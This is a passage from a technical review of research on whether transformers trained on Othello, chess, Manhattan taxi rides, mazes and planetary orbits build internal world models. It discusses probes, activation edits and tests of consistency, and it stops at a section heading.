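In *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025), Singh, Wen and colleagues looked for simple rules among the network's neurons. Two members of the team had already helped to find one in 2024, in a second-layer neuron. If the latest move was A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, this neuron shifts the representation of B4, C4 and D4 towards "yours". The four squares form a vertical line from the top edge to the centre. The rule does not need to check that D4 is occupied, because central squares are never empty.

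Suppose B4 and C4 are white, D4 is black, and Black plays A4. This traps the two white discs, so they turn black. White moves next, and from White's side all three discs are now "yours", as the rule predicts. But the rule doesn't check the colours of B4 and C4. If B4 was already black, A4 traps nothing in this column, so Black must have trapped discs in another direction for the move to be legal. The table shows what happens in four cases.

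| B4, C4, D4 before Black plays A4 | After the move | Where the rule is right |
|---|---|---|
| White, white, black | Black, black, black | All three squares |
| White, black, white | Black, black, white | B4 and C4 |
| Black, white, black | Black, white, black | B4 and D4 |
| Black, white, white | Black, white, white | B4 only |

The three squares have eight possible colourings. The rule gets every square right in three of them and at least one square wrong in four others. In the eighth, where all three discs are white, the rule is right only if the white line continues to a black disc further down. The rule is therefore a heuristic, and a line in another column would need its own neuron.

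Later layers contain neurons that respond to patterns on the current board, such as an empty square with one of the opponent's discs diagonally next to it and one of the player's own discs beyond that. To find more of them, Singh and colleagues fitted each neuron with a decision tree that predicts its activation from at most four yes-or-no questions about the board and the latest move. In the sixth layer, these trees predicted the activations of 913 of the 2,048 neurons with an R² above 0.7. The network still chose legal moves with high accuracy when the researchers replaced these neurons with their trees, but accuracy fell sharply when they removed the neurons instead.

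They also switched off the neurons for one pattern at a time. If these neurons detect a particular diagonal, switching them off should make a move much less probable when that diagonal makes it legal, but not when a different line does. For the 48 squares outside the middle of the board, the move's probability fell by an average of 6.2 percentage points in the first case and 3.1 in the second. It fell to less than 1% of its original value in 7.7% of positions in the first case and 0.76% in the second. Both differences are in the predicted direction, but in most positions the move kept a good part of its probability. Singh and colleagues conclude that the network also has mechanisms that their trees don't capture.

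### How a patchwork produces a board

In an invented example, the neuron for A4 wrongly pushes C4 one unit towards "yours", while several other neurons together push it three units towards "mine". A linear probe reads only the sum of these pushes in the residual stream, so it correctly classifies C4 as "mine". If enough overlapping rules offset one another's errors, the network can represent the board accurately without having a single procedure for updating it.

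Representing the board in the middle layers also saves space. Each pattern that makes a move legal consists of an empty square, a direction and a number of trapped discs, and there are 960 such patterns for the 60 playable squares. With the board represented, the earlier layers only have to update the squares and the later ones only have to check the 960 patterns, so the network doesn't have to connect each pattern to the many sequences of moves that can produce it. The network has 16,384 feed-forward neurons, more than enough for each pattern to have its own.

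One written sentence can cover all 960 patterns, but a program that applied it to every square at once would also carry out hundreds of local checks. Separate neurons for separate places therefore do not by themselves show that the network lacks a general rule. The neuron for A4 is better evidence that it lacks one, because that neuron leaves out a condition that the true rule includes. For Othello, then, the world model lies in the representation of the board, which the network produces and uses at least partly through heuristics.

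The network may sometimes find legal moves without first computing the whole board. Nanda and colleagues found that from about the middle of the game, the legal moves sometimes became readable in an earlier layer than the complete board, and that this happened more often as the game went on. Towards the end, most squares are full and an empty one is more likely to be legal, so a shortcut may be enough. But editing the network's representation of the board in late positions still worked, with an average of 0.11 errors compared with 1.99 without the edit, so the network seems to use both shortcuts and the board.

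Its errors are also concentrated late in the game. In *From States to Dynamics*, Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026) added up the probability the network gives to all illegal moves. The total stays low for most of the game but reaches 7.1% at move 58. This is compatible with the 0.01% error that Li and colleagues reported, because they checked only the most probable move.

### What squares and games share

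A probe with separate directions for "mine", "yours" and "empty" at each of the 64 squares has 192 directions. It treats "A4 is mine" and "B4 is mine" as unrelated facts. Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, built a probe that has one vector r for each square and one vector f for each label. It turns the activations into a matrix B and gives every combination the score

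rᵀBf.

This probe uses the same three label vectors for every square. It reached 99% accuracy, and edits based on it produced almost no errors, even when the researchers changed several squares at once. The vectors for the squares also formed a curved sheet that showed the board's rows and columns, although the network had received the squares only as unrelated tokens.

Lee and colleagues note that their probe has 56,582 parameters, compared with 98,304 for the separate directions. But only the differences between a square's three scores matter, so two directions per square, or 65,536 parameters, would have been enough. The new probe has about 14% fewer parameters than that. The labels work in the same way on every square, but representing the squares still takes nearly as many dimensions as there are squares.

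In *MetaOthello*, Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) found stronger evidence of sharing between games. They trained networks on mixtures of ordinary Othello and its variants. In one variant, trapped discs disappear instead of changing colour, and a move only has to be next to one of the player's own discs. A probe fitted to one game could be used to edit the network's representation of the board in the other nearly as well as a probe fitted to that other game. This would not work if the network kept a separate model for each set of rules.

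Another variant kept the rules of Othello but scrambled which token named each square. The probe directions for the two versions looked unrelated, with an average similarity of 0.03. After Chawla and colleagues rotated one set to fit the other, the similarity was 0.98, compared with 0.68 when they did the same with random directions. When they ran ordinary games through the network and rotated its activations partway through, it predicted the corresponding moves under the scrambled names almost perfectly. The network's representation of the board therefore depends on how the squares are related in play, and hardly at all on which tokens name them.

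### Championship games and other networks

The evidence that networks represent the board is weaker for those trained on human games. Cao and colleagues, summarising results from Vafa and colleagues, report that the network trained on championship games can predict a move after one sequence and reject it after another that leads to the same board. Replacing a small fraction of its moves with other legal moves causes it to make an illegal move in most games. The network trained on random games did not have this weakness. It had seen far more games, and random play visits many positions that experts avoid.

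In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven kinds of language model, including Llama-2 and Mistral, on different numbers of Othello games. Models trained from scratch on 20,000 random games chose an illegal move 24% to 38% of the time. The error rate fell to between 8% and 16% with 2 million games, and to below 0.1% for every model with the full set of more than 20 million. When the models had to produce two moves in a row, the error rate was about 3% to 6% even with the full set. Models first trained on ordinary text usually did worse.

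Yuan and Søgaard also found that a linear map could closely align one model's activations with another's, with similarities of 0.69 to 0.97. They consider this stronger evidence for an internal board than the earlier probes. But the models in this comparison had trained on only 20,000 games, and those trained on random games still chose illegal moves about a quarter of the time or more. Evidently, models' activations can align even when the models have no accurate board. The models might have learned the same statistics about which moves tend to occur at which stage of the game, and the comparison included no edits that could rule this out.

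### A chess network that estimates skill

Human games might have produced weaker board representations in Othello because there were so few of them. Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, tested this with 16 million chess games from the website Lichess, about 120 times as many as in the championship Othello set. He trained transformers with 8 and 16 layers to predict each game one character at a time. The larger one made legal moves 99.8% of the time and scored 64% against the weakest setting of the chess program Stockfish. In a sample of 100 of its games, all had diverged from every game in the training data by the tenth turn.

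A chess probe has to distinguish 13 possibilities for each square: empty, or one of six kinds of piece on either side. With "mine" and "yours" labels, linear probes correctly classified 99.6% of squares in the larger network, compared with about 75% in an untrained one. Karvonen then picked a piece that the network was about to move and subtracted the vector for that piece on that square, leaving the text of the game unchanged. Without the edit, only about 41% of the network's moves were legal on a board without the piece, mostly because it kept moving the missing piece. The edit raised this to 92%, although it also made the positions of some other pieces less distinct. So a network can form a usable internal board from human games if there are enough of them.

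Player strength is another hidden variable in human games, and it affects which moves come next. Karvonen fitted a probe to tell players with Elo ratings (the standard measure of chess strength) below 1550 from those above 2050. The probe was right 90.5% of the time, compared with 69.3% in an untrained network. He then subtracted the average activations in weak players' games from those in strong players' games to get a "skill vector".

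Adding this vector barely improved the larger network's play from the normal starting position, raising its score against Stockfish from 69.6% to 72.3%. Subtracting it reduced the score to 11.9%. Adding it helped much more in games that began with 20 random moves, raising the score from 16.7% to 43.2%. The skill probe had classified 99.4% of such games as played by weak players. The network's model of the players seems to have affected how it used its model of the board, so that it predicted the bad moves it would expect from players who had reached such a position, even though it could produce better ones.

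### Opponents that look for illegal moves

*Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (Balogh and Jelasity, 2026) tests 24 chess networks against opponents that always move legally but try to provoke an illegal reply. The strongest opponent plays the legal move after which the network gives the highest probability to any single illegal reply.

Balogh and Jelasity trained networks with the same 86-million-parameter architecture on six sets of games, using each of two objectives on each set. The usual objective is to predict the next token of the game. The alternative is to spread probability evenly over everything the rules allow, so that a network can learn to tell an illegal move from a legal but bad one. They then repeated the training with an added linear probe that had to learn the board at the same time.

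Each test game started from ten moves of a training game. The table covers the networks without the added probe. It gives the share of games in which the network eventually made an illegal move when it chose among its four most probable tokens at each step.

| Training games | Next token, random opponent | Next token, strongest opponent | All legal moves, random opponent | All legal moves, strongest opponent |
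|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500,000 random | 96.3% | 99.8% | 99.0% | 100.0% |
| 2 million random | 88.6% | 99.5% | 97.1% | 99.7% |
| 10 million random | 70.3% | 95.8% | 90.3% | 97.4% |
| 500,000 high-quality | 95.4% | 99.8% | 99.8% | 100.0% |
| 8 million by Stockfish | 32.6% | 78.7% | 92.6% | 98.1% |
| 16 million from Lichess | 24.6% | 65.4% | 91.2% | 97.9% |

These figures count whole games, so they look worse than rates per move. On ordinary test games, the networks with the three largest training sets made legal moves between 99.75% and 99.98% of the time. At those rates, a network making 70 moves per game would make at least one illegal move in about 1% to 16% of games by chance. The strongest opponent caused failures far more often.

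Many of the failures that make the alternative objective look harmful in the table came very late in games. No training game was longer than 150 moves, and many of the networks trained with this objective suddenly became unreliable beyond that length. Up to that length, networks trained on random games were more reliable with the alternative objective than with the usual one. The legal moves in a chess position hardly depend on how many moves came before, so the sudden failure suggests that these networks relied on more than the board.

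The Lichess network with the usual objective appears to be the most reliable, but its reliability depended on familiar openings. When the network always chose its most probable token, the strongest opponent succeeded in just under 40% of games that began with moves from the training data, 67% of those that began with 20 random moves, and 86% of those that began with 60. Balogh and Jelasity suggest that networks trained on good games tend to steer play back towards familiar positions, which hides gaps in what they have learned.

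### Whether the chess networks use the board

Balogh and Jelasity also conclude that the board found by their probes has no causal role in most of the networks. One of their opponents chose the moves that most increased the probe's error, which should have led to many illegal moves if the network relied on that board. When the network trained on 10 million random games always chose its most probable token, this opponent provoked an illegal move in 54% of games, compared with 67% for an opponent that moved at random. In networks with large training sets, only 2% to 19% of the illegal moves it provoked would have been legal on the board that the probe read, so an error in that board could not explain most of them. Training a network and a probe together also made little difference to the failure rates.

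This experiment and Karvonen's looked at different layers, which could explain why their results seem to contradict each other. Balogh and Jelasity's probes read only the last layer, whose activations go straight to the step that produces the output. By then the network may have finished using the board to choose a move, even if a probe can still read it. Karvonen tested edits to one layer at a time in his 8-layer network. An edit at the fifth layer made 85.5% of the moves legal on the changed board, while an edit at the eighth gave 42.5%, hardly more than the 41% without any edit.

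The illegal moves could have at least two causes. The middle layers might represent the wrong board, and later layers might correct it too late to change the move. Or the board might be right in every layer, but the heuristics that turn it into legal moves might fail in unfamiliar positions. Reading and editing the middle layers during the adversarial games would help distinguish these explanations, but Balogh and Jelasity tested only the last layer.

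## Street navigation in Manhattan

The rules of Othello fit in a few lines of code, but no rule generates the streets of Manhattan, so a network that gives directions there has to store information about them. Vafa and colleagues describe Manhattan as 4,580 intersections joined by 9,846 streets, where a street is one block in one direction. Recording where a street leads and its compass direction takes about 15 bits, so the whole map takes about 150,000 bits. A table giving the best next turn for every combination of current intersection and destination has 21 million entries, each taking about one bit because intersections typically have two exits. If networks store 3.6 bits per parameter, as Morris and colleagues measured, even the smallest network in the experiment could hold this table fifteen times over. To use either the map or the table, the network must also track which intersection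 the taxi has reached, because the training text names no intersections other than the start and the destination.

### Taxi rides as text

Each ride consists of a token for the origin, a token for the destination, a list of compass directions such as "N" or "SW", and a token that ends the ride. Vafa and colleagues generated rides in three ways. For *shortest paths*, they took pickup and drop-off points from taxi records of early 2014 and computed the shortest route between them. For *noisy shortest paths*, they first lengthened the streets by random amounts to imitate traffic, using 50 different sets of delays. For *random walks*, they chose a random starting point, took a random street at every intersection, and recorded the walk's endpoint as the destination.

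The researchers trained networks with 89 million and 1.5 billion parameters on each kind of ride, then analysed the one that predicted new rides best. This was the smaller network for shortest paths and the larger one for noisy shortest paths and random walks.

| Training rides | Number of rides | Legal next turn | Probe finds current intersection | Sequence compression score | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
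|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 2.9 million | 100% | 91% | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Noisy shortest paths | 31 million | 100% | 92% | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 91 million | 100% | 99% | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

All three networks have excellent scores on the older tests, in the third and fourth columns (the 100% figures are rounded). Between 96% and 99% of their complete rides were valid, and 97% of the shortest-path network's rides were the shortest possible. Their sequence compression scores are much worse. For this test, Vafa and colleagues took pairs of routes to the same intersection with the same destination. They sampled 30 continuations after one route, and the pair failed if any turn in them had a probability below 1% after the other route. When they looked only one turn ahead, the random-walk network scored 100%.

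The choice of a 1% threshold affects the result considerably. At a threshold of one in ten thousand, the random-walk network's sequence compression score was 0.79 and its distinction recall was still 0.97. At one in a million, the compression score rose to 0.99, but recall fell to 0.11 because the network accepted almost anything. The two networks trained on shortest paths scored poorly on at least one of the measures at every threshold.

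Vafa and colleagues then forced the networks to take detours. At each turn, with a fixed probability, they replaced the network's choice with a random legal turn, always leaving a way to reach the destination. The table gives the share of valid rides. For the last column, they replaced the random turn with the legal turn to which the network gave the lowest probability.

| Training rides | No detours | 1% of turns | 10% | 50% | 75% | 75%, least likely turn |
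|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Noisy shortest paths | 96% | 52% | 3% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Random walks | 99% | 99% | 100% | 97% | 74% | 51% |

The collapse after a few detours that press accounts often describe happened only in the networks trained on shortest paths. The network trained on random walks performed well until detours made up most of the ride.

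Even so, the map implied by the network's rides looked nothing like Manhattan. Vafa and colleagues asked it for directions between 6,400 pairs of intersections and drew the streets that the directions required. Their algorithm used real streets wherever it could and added a new one only when a turn matched no real street. Some of the added streets were labelled north-west but ran east, and others would need flyovers. As a control, the researchers took correct rides and changed one direction at random in some of them, matching the number of rides the network had got wrong. These rides produced a map much closer to the real one, so isolated errors could not explain the network's false streets.

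The control does not cover a driver who has a good map but loses his place and carries on from the wrong corner, because every other turn in the altered rides still follows the true route. The paper nevertheless concluded that the network had no coherent map. Ashesh Rambachan, one of the paper's authors, said more generally in IBM's *How smart is machine intelligence?* that generative models can produce impressive outputs "without recovering the underlying world model". He added that people naturally assume otherwise because it is hard to imagine a person who can find the way across New York without knowing its map.

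### A map inside the random-walk network

In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas examined the activations of the large random-walk network. For each intersection, they averaged the activations over many visits and subtracted the average over all intersections. They call the resulting direction the intersection's feature. To read the taxi's position, they found the intersection whose average was closest to the current activations. At layer 18 of 48, this method was right at least 90% of the time for 99.6% of intersections, on rides they had not used to compute the averages.

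The researchers tested whether the network uses these features with an edit they call teleportation. Suppose a taxi must go north from one corner to reach its destination, but west from another. The researchers let the network drive to the first corner, then subtracted that corner's feature from the activations and added the other corner's. If the network relies on the feature, it should now go west. In 200 trials, it made the turn that suited the new position 93% of the time, compared with 0% without the edit and 8% when they used the features of random intersections. Across a larger set of trials, the edit worked more than half the time for 94% of the 4,202 intersections they could test.

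A map also has to show which intersections the streets connect. In a steering test, the researchers inserted an intersection's feature into an otherwise uninformative prompt, gave the network a move, and checked which feature grew most. For 76.6% of 8,934 streets, it was the feature for the correct next intersection. In a probing test, they fitted one linear probe per compass direction to predict which intersection that direction would lead to, using the network's activations during a ride. The probes were right 89.2% of the time at intersections held out from the fitting, with more than 4,500 possible answers.

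Of the two tests, only steering shows the network updating its own position, but its results were erratic. As a smaller network trained, its steering results got worse while its probing results improved. Beckmann and colleagues suspect the artificial prompt is the cause, because it contains only one earlier position, while on normal rides the network computes its position from many. When they erased the position features at all earlier moves, the share of correct positions fell from 99.8% to 14.8% on rides of about 30 moves. Keeping the position features at the last six moves restored it to 91.7%. Erasing the features that represent the earlier moves themselves made almost no difference, so the network does not recompute its position from the full list of turns.

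### The goal compass

A taxi that knows its position and the legal turns still has to choose between them. Beckmann and colleagues sorted moments from many rides into 16 groups by the bearing θ of the destination, and computed the average activations μ for each group. They combined the averages into two directions,

v_cos = Σ cos(θ)μ and v_sin = Σ sin(θ)μ.

For any new activations h, the products h·v_cos and h·v_sin are the coordinates of a point in a plane, and the angle of that point gives the destination's bearing. On new rides, the median error was 18.1 degrees. The researchers call this representation the *goal compass*. When they set it to a chosen bearing, the taxi headed that way, again with a median error of about 18 degrees over 12 moves.

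The position features strongly raise the scores of legal moves and lower those of illegal ones, while the compass raises the scores of moves towards the destination. After the researchers removed the compass, more than 99% of the network's moves were still legal, but it reached only 23% of destinations 18 to 32 moves away, down from 94%.

Although the network was trained on random walks, it predicts turns better if it represents the bearing of its destination. The destination of each training ride is the place where the walk ended, so turns towards it are somewhat more common than turns away from it. The network also imitates the wandering in its training data. In one test, its rides were on average 3.7 times as long as the shortest route. Changing the activations along a single direction cut this to 1.3 times, although slightly fewer rides then ended at the destination. The network therefore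 had enough information to produce fairly direct routes, and its wandering was an accurate prediction of how random walks behave.

### More intersections than dimensions

The network has 1,600 activations per token at each layer, so at most 1,600 directions can be at right angles to one another. It has to represent more than 4,500 intersections, so their directions must overlap, an arrangement called *superposition*. 90% of the variation between the intersections' features lies in only 244 dimensions, and a feature is on average 48 degrees from its nearest neighbour.

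Overlap causes interference. Let u be the direction of the true intersection's feature and u′ that of a wrong one, both of length 1. After subtracting the overall average, the activations are

wu + n,

where w is the strength of the position signal and n is everything else. The true feature reads w. The wrong feature reads w cos φ + n·u′, where φ is the angle between the two directions, because part of the true signal also points its way. The wrong feature is therefore the stronger one whenever

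n·u′ > w(1 − cos φ).

At 48 degrees, cos φ is about 0.67, so noise only has to equal about a third of the signal, whereas at right angles it would have to equal all of it.

### From a weak signal to an illegal turn

Beckmann and colleagues applied this account to rides like those behind the false map. The origins and destinations in that test were typically 32 moves apart, compared with 9 in training. The network made an illegal turn in 8.5% of these rides. More than half of the illegal turns came after at least 60 moves, with at least 20 still to go. The position signal became much weaker at such moments, which made up 5.4% of the test and 0.1% of the training data.

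When a wrong intersection's feature has cos φ = 0.38 and the signal is strong, at about 450, noise in that feature's direction has to exceed 279 before the network mistakes one intersection for the other. Typical noise is around 50, so this almost never happens. If the signal falls to 244, noise of 151 is enough. The network then favours turns that are legal at the wrong intersection, some of which may not exist where the taxi really is. These are the median figures for errors called *fatal slips*, which account for 25% of the illegal turns.

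The remaining illegal turns also mostly involve a weak signal and noise. In 24% of cases, the true feature was still the strongest, but several wrong ones together pushed the network into an illegal turn. In 29%, the signal had become so weak (a median of 171) that the strongest feature had almost nothing in common with the true one. In 16%, a separate feature that promotes giving up had become active late in a long ride, and the noise was unusually high. Removing the noise while keeping the true signal eliminated between 63% and 90% of the probability of illegal turns, depending on the type of failure. Weakening the signal and adding noise could also cause illegal turns in rides that were going well.

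Many slips do no harm because the network groups its overlapping features by which moves are legal. The intersections fall into 104 groups, each with its own set of legal moves, and 91% of the features are closer to the average of their own group than to that of any other. A weak signal is most easily confused with a nearby feature, so the network tends to mistake a corner with exits to the north and east for another with the same exits. Its next turn is then still legal, and its record of earlier positions usually corrects the mistake within a few moves. Beckmann and colleagues call this arrangement *affordance packing*. In the smaller network they followed through training, the grouping appeared early. After 1,500 of 300,000 training steps, the network had the complete set of legal moves right for 87% of intersections, although only 9% of intersections could be told apart reliably.

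In a final test, the researchers added the true intersection's feature to the activations after every move. The share of rides without an illegal turn rose from 91.5% to 97.3%, which removed about two thirds of the failures. This shows that the network can use its knowledge of legal turns when its position signal is clear. The intervention helps diagnose the problem but does not fix the network, since the researchers had to look up the true position on the real map. It also closed less of the gap to a perfect score on the other tests. Success with the least likely detours rose from 63.1% to 71.9%, and the sequence compression score rose from 0.52 to 0.69, so a weak position signal cannot be the only problem.

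### What the low score measured

Beckmann and colleagues checked 146 pairs of routes like those used for the sequence compression score. For every pair, including the 94 that failed the test, the activations after both routes gave the correct shared intersection.

The failures arose later, in the continuations. The researchers took 60 pairs of 12-move routes and changed only the destination. The score was 0.98 when the destination was up to 4 moves away and 0.17 when it was more than 60 moves away, although the network still had the right position at the start. The continuations to these distant destinations had a median length of 85 moves. Thirty of them contain about 2,500 turns, and one turn below the threshold is enough to fail the pair. A low score on this test can therefore come from losing the correct position at any point in a long continuation.

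A high score can also be misleading. Early in its training, the smaller network scored 0.40 when fewer than 2% of its rides stayed on real streets, because its wrong continuations were consistent with one another. The random-walk network's outputs are still inconsistent, but the evidence from its activations contradicts Vafa and colleagues' further inference that it lacked a map.

### Where the maps really are poor

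The rehabilitation does not extend to the networks trained on shortest paths. Beckmann and colleagues applied the same tests to all three.

| Training rides | Intersections decoded reliably | Teleportation usually works | Streets found by probing | Long rides without an illegal turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 12.7% | 14.9% | 23.5% | 71.7% |
| Noisy shortest paths | 17.1% | 16.9% | 12.2% | 74.7% |
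| Random walks | 99.6% | 94.0% | 89.2% | 91.5% |

The figure of 12.7% depends partly on the method. In a separate test on the shortest-path network, a trained linear probe identified the current intersection 92.3% of the time, against 53.9% for the averaged features. However, editing with the probe's directions changed the network's turns only 20.5% of the time, against 35.5% with the averages. The network contains information about position, as Vafa and colleagues' probe had shown, but there is little sign that it uses this information as a map. Both shortest-path networks do have a working goal compass, which, together with knowledge of the usual routes, may be all they need for ordinary rides.

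The difference probably comes from the kind of rides each network trained on, not the amount of training. The noisy-shortest-path network has the same architecture as the random-walk network and processed almost twice as many tokens, counting repeats (8.4 billion against 4.7 billion), although the random walks included three times as many different rides. A random walk can take any exit, so a network that predicts it well has to learn every exit of every intersection. On a shortest path, the destination nearly determines the next turn, and streets on few good routes seldom appear. Detours put the taxi on those streets. The Othello networks showed the same contrast, with sequence compression scores of 0.98 after training on random games and 0.00 after training on championship games.

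In *Cognitive Maps in Language Models*, Baumgartner, Burgess and colleagues (2025) found a similar contrast in four-by-four grids of nodes. They renamed the nodes in every training example, so their networks could not store a map in their weights and had to build one from the text. One network learned to continue random walks. Another received a walk that visited every node once and had to produce the shortest path between two nodes.

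The researchers erased the activations of all earlier direction tokens at different layers. Erasing them in the early layers ruined the random-walk network's ability to complete long loops, but erasing them from layer 8 of 12 onwards made no difference, so by then the network had turned the directions into a position. The shortest-path network needed the directions in every layer. It was perfect on the task it had trained on, but scored 0% when the walk in the prompt had a different length.

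The random-walk network also used a shortcut. After two or three steps it nearly always predicted a return to the previous node, which is always legal. Its accuracy fell from 100% to 71% at around 11 steps, then recovered to over 96% beyond 30, when the walk had revealed enough of the grid for a map to help. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of data, because the networks also had different tasks. But when the researchers trained the shortest-path network further on prompts with random walks, it handled more kinds of prompt and still depended on the directions throughout.

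### Changing what the network has to predict

Ordinary training doesn't directly push a transformer to summarise a ride, because attention lets it look up any earlier token. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (Teoh, Tomar and colleagues, 2025) adds a training objective that does. Let h_t be the transformer's last-layer activations after token t. During training, a small extra network predicts h_{t+1} from only h_t and the next token. Training adjusts both the transformer and the extra network to reduce the prediction error, so the transformer learns activations that are easy to update one token at a time.

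Teoh and colleagues prove that if both kinds of prediction were perfect, h_t would contain everything in the earlier text that matters for predicting the rest. One could then predict the next token from h_t, compute h_{t+1} from h_t and that token, and repeat to the end of the sequence without consulting the earlier text. Perfect next-token prediction alone doesn't guarantee this.

They trained narrower networks than Vafa and colleagues' large one on the same random walks, for six passes through the data instead of one. The network trained with next-latent prediction had a sequence compression score of 0.71, compared with 0.65 for ordinary training. With random detours on 75% of turns, it completed 95% of rides instead of 85%. Its last-layer activations used the equivalent of about 53 independent dimensions instead of 160. A network trained to predict several tokens at once used 58 dimensions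 and completed the same share of rides with detours, but its sequence compression score was 0.64, so compact activations evidently do not ensure consistent predictions.

When Beckmann and colleagues tested the released networks with Vafa and colleagues' original code, next-latent prediction had a smaller advantage. The network trained with it scored 0.56, compared with 0.52 without it, and completed 78.5% of rides under the least likely detours, compared with 77.5%. Next-latent prediction improved the network's map more. Probes found 94.8% of streets with it and 81.9% without it, and under test conditions the network mistook its position less than half as often.

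A better training objective does not make up for uninformative rides. In *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) trained networks on the shortest-path data to predict up to eight tokens ahead, and added a penalty that tied these predictions to the network's later activations. The sequence compression score rose only from 0.11 to 0.14. In Vafa and colleagues' experiment, switching from shortest paths to random walks had raised it from 0.10 to 0.50, though with a larger network and far more text.

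### Mazes

The taxi networks had to learn one map during training. In *Transformers Use Causal World Models in Maze-Solving Tasks*, Spies, Edwards and colleagues (2024) studied two small transformers that received a new maze in every prompt. Each prompt listed the maze's connected pairs of cells in random order, and the transformer had to write out the path from one cell to another. One transformer solved 96.6% of mazes and the other 94.3%. An earlier paper, *Linearly Structured World Representations in Maze-Solving Transformers*, reported that such networks begin to represent the maze's structure at about the time their performance on new mazes improves sharply.

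In both of Spies and colleagues' maze networks, the first attention layer copied the two cells of each connection to the semicolon that followed them in the prompt. To find out how the networks stored the result, the researchers trained a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that rewrites activations as a combination of a few features from a large set. This method can separate features in superposition. One maze network had a single feature for almost every connection, while the other combined a feature for the particular connection with a general one for semicolons.

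Switching on the feature for a connection missing from the maze made the networks plan paths through the gap. Switching off the feature for a real connection worked less well. In the network that used two features, adding a connection succeeded in 35% of cases. That network always failed when the prompt listed more connections than had appeared in its training mazes, apparently because it had never learned to handle the later positions in a longer list. Adding the extra connection directly to the activations avoided this problem, so in those cases the network could plan on a maze that it could not have processed from a prompt.

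## Planetary orbits

Astronomers have found two correct ways to describe how a planet moves, whereas a street map has one correct layout. In the early seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler worked out that every planet follows an ellipse with the sun at one focus and moves faster when it is closer to the sun. Fitting such an ellipse to a planet's past positions makes it possible to predict its path years ahead. Kepler's rules don't explain why the orbit is an ellipse, and they apply only to orbits. Isaac Newton later derived them from a law of gravitation that also covers pendulums and cannonballs. A network that predicts orbits well could be using Kepler's rules, Newton's law, or something else.

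### Two ways to continue an orbit

According to Newton's law, two bodies with masses m₁ and m₂ at a distance r attract each other with a force

F = G m₁m₂ / r²,

where G is a constant. Doubling the distance cuts the force to a quarter. A planet's acceleration is this force divided by its own mass, so it depends only on the distance and the star's mass, M. Let p(t) be the planet's position relative to a much heavier star. If someone records it at short intervals Δt, the next position is approximately

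p(t+Δt) ≈ 2p(t) − p(t−Δt) − GM p(t) Δt² / r³.

The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line, and the third bends its path towards the star. A Newtonian model therefore has to track the state of the system: the masses, relative positions and relative velocities. The last two positions give the velocity, so a model that has a value for M doesn't need any earlier positions.

A Keplerian model instead uses the whole record to estimate the ellipse's fixed size, shape and orientation, and then moves the planet along the curve. In Andreas's comparison, the orrery with its built-in orbits is Keplerian and the computer simulation is Newtonian. For a single planet, both models give the same path, so even perfect forecasts can't show which model a network uses.

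### The inductive bias probe

*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) looks for the difference by training the network on a new task. Any small set of examples fits many rules, and a learner's *inductive bias* is its tendency to favour some of them over others. A network that has learned Newtonian mechanics should favour rules that depend on the Newtonian state.

The simplest version of their test uses a walker on a line of five squares, with tokens for left, right and stay. The researchers give each square a random label, 0 or 1. They fine-tune the network (train it further) on 100 walks, each paired with the label of the square where it ends, and collect its predictions for other walks. They do this for 100 random labellings, starting from the original network each time. If the network extrapolates from the walker's position, two walks that end on the same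 square should always get the same prediction, and walks that end on different squares should often get different ones. The researchers score each property separately.

Orbits have continuous states, so the researchers replace the labels with random weighted sums of the masses, positions and velocities. Each of the 100 datasets gives the value of one such sum at a single moment in each of 100 orbits. The researchers fine-tune a copy of the network on each dataset, run all the copies on the same held-out orbits, and measure how far apart the predictions are for each pair of inputs. They do the same with an *oracle*, a simple function fitted to the true states. If the network extrapolates from the state, its predictions should be close for the pairs where the oracle's are close.

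Unlike a linear probe, this test doesn't depend on how the researcher labels the state. In Othello, labeling discs as "black" or as "mine" gives the same result, because the test only uses whether two boards are equal. It is also stricter, since a network can represent a state that fine-tuning doesn't use.

### Accurate orbits and wrong forces

Vafa and colleagues simulated 10 million solar systems with one to ten planets each and recorded the planets' coordinates every week or every six months. They divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins between −50 and 50 astronomical units (AU; one AU is the distance from Earth to the sun). They then trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on the resulting 20 billion tokens.

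The transformer's R² on new systems was above 0.9999. This is less impressive than it looks, because repeating a planet's last position would score about 0.998, according to the paper's error figures. But when predicting one step ahead, the transformer's squared error was about 6,000 times smaller than this crude method's, and at 100 steps ahead it was about 1,000 times smaller.

The model did poorly on the inductive bias probe. Its fine-tuned copies often made similar predictions for orbits in very different states, and different predictions for orbits in similar states.

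Vafa and colleagues also fine-tuned the transformer to predict the forces on the planets in our solar system, giving it the true force at 1% of the points. They rescaled the forces so that the largest in each orbit was 1, which removes the masses from the problem. The predicted forces still had the wrong directions and magnitudes. A method that looked up the two labelled points with the most similar true states did well.

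To find out what law the predictions followed, they fine-tuned the transformer on the strength of the force in about 10,000 systems. They then used symbolic regression, a program that searches for a short formula, to express its predictions in terms of r, m₁ and m₂. They repeated the search on five random samples of points, which they call galaxies. For the method with the true states, the search found Newton's law every time. For the transformer it found five different formulas, among them

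F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁)) and F ∝ sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁).

Three of the five formulas don't contain the distance. Vafa and colleagues conclude that the transformer extrapolates as if it constructed a different law for each sample. But all five samples came from the same fine-tuned network and the same kind of solar system. If no short formula describes the network's predictions, the search may return a different poorly fitting formula for each sample. The formulas are therefore stronger evidence that the network doesn't use Newton's law than that it uses five other laws.

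A light planet's mass has almost no effect on its path, so the full force cannot be worked out from the coordinates alone. The researchers reduced this problem by labelling two points in every test orbit, which leaves only the distance to vary. They also trained another transformer on pairs of bodies with similar masses, where both masses affect the motion. Its result was just as poor, with the formula F ∝ m₁/exp(r).

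### States with the same permitted moves

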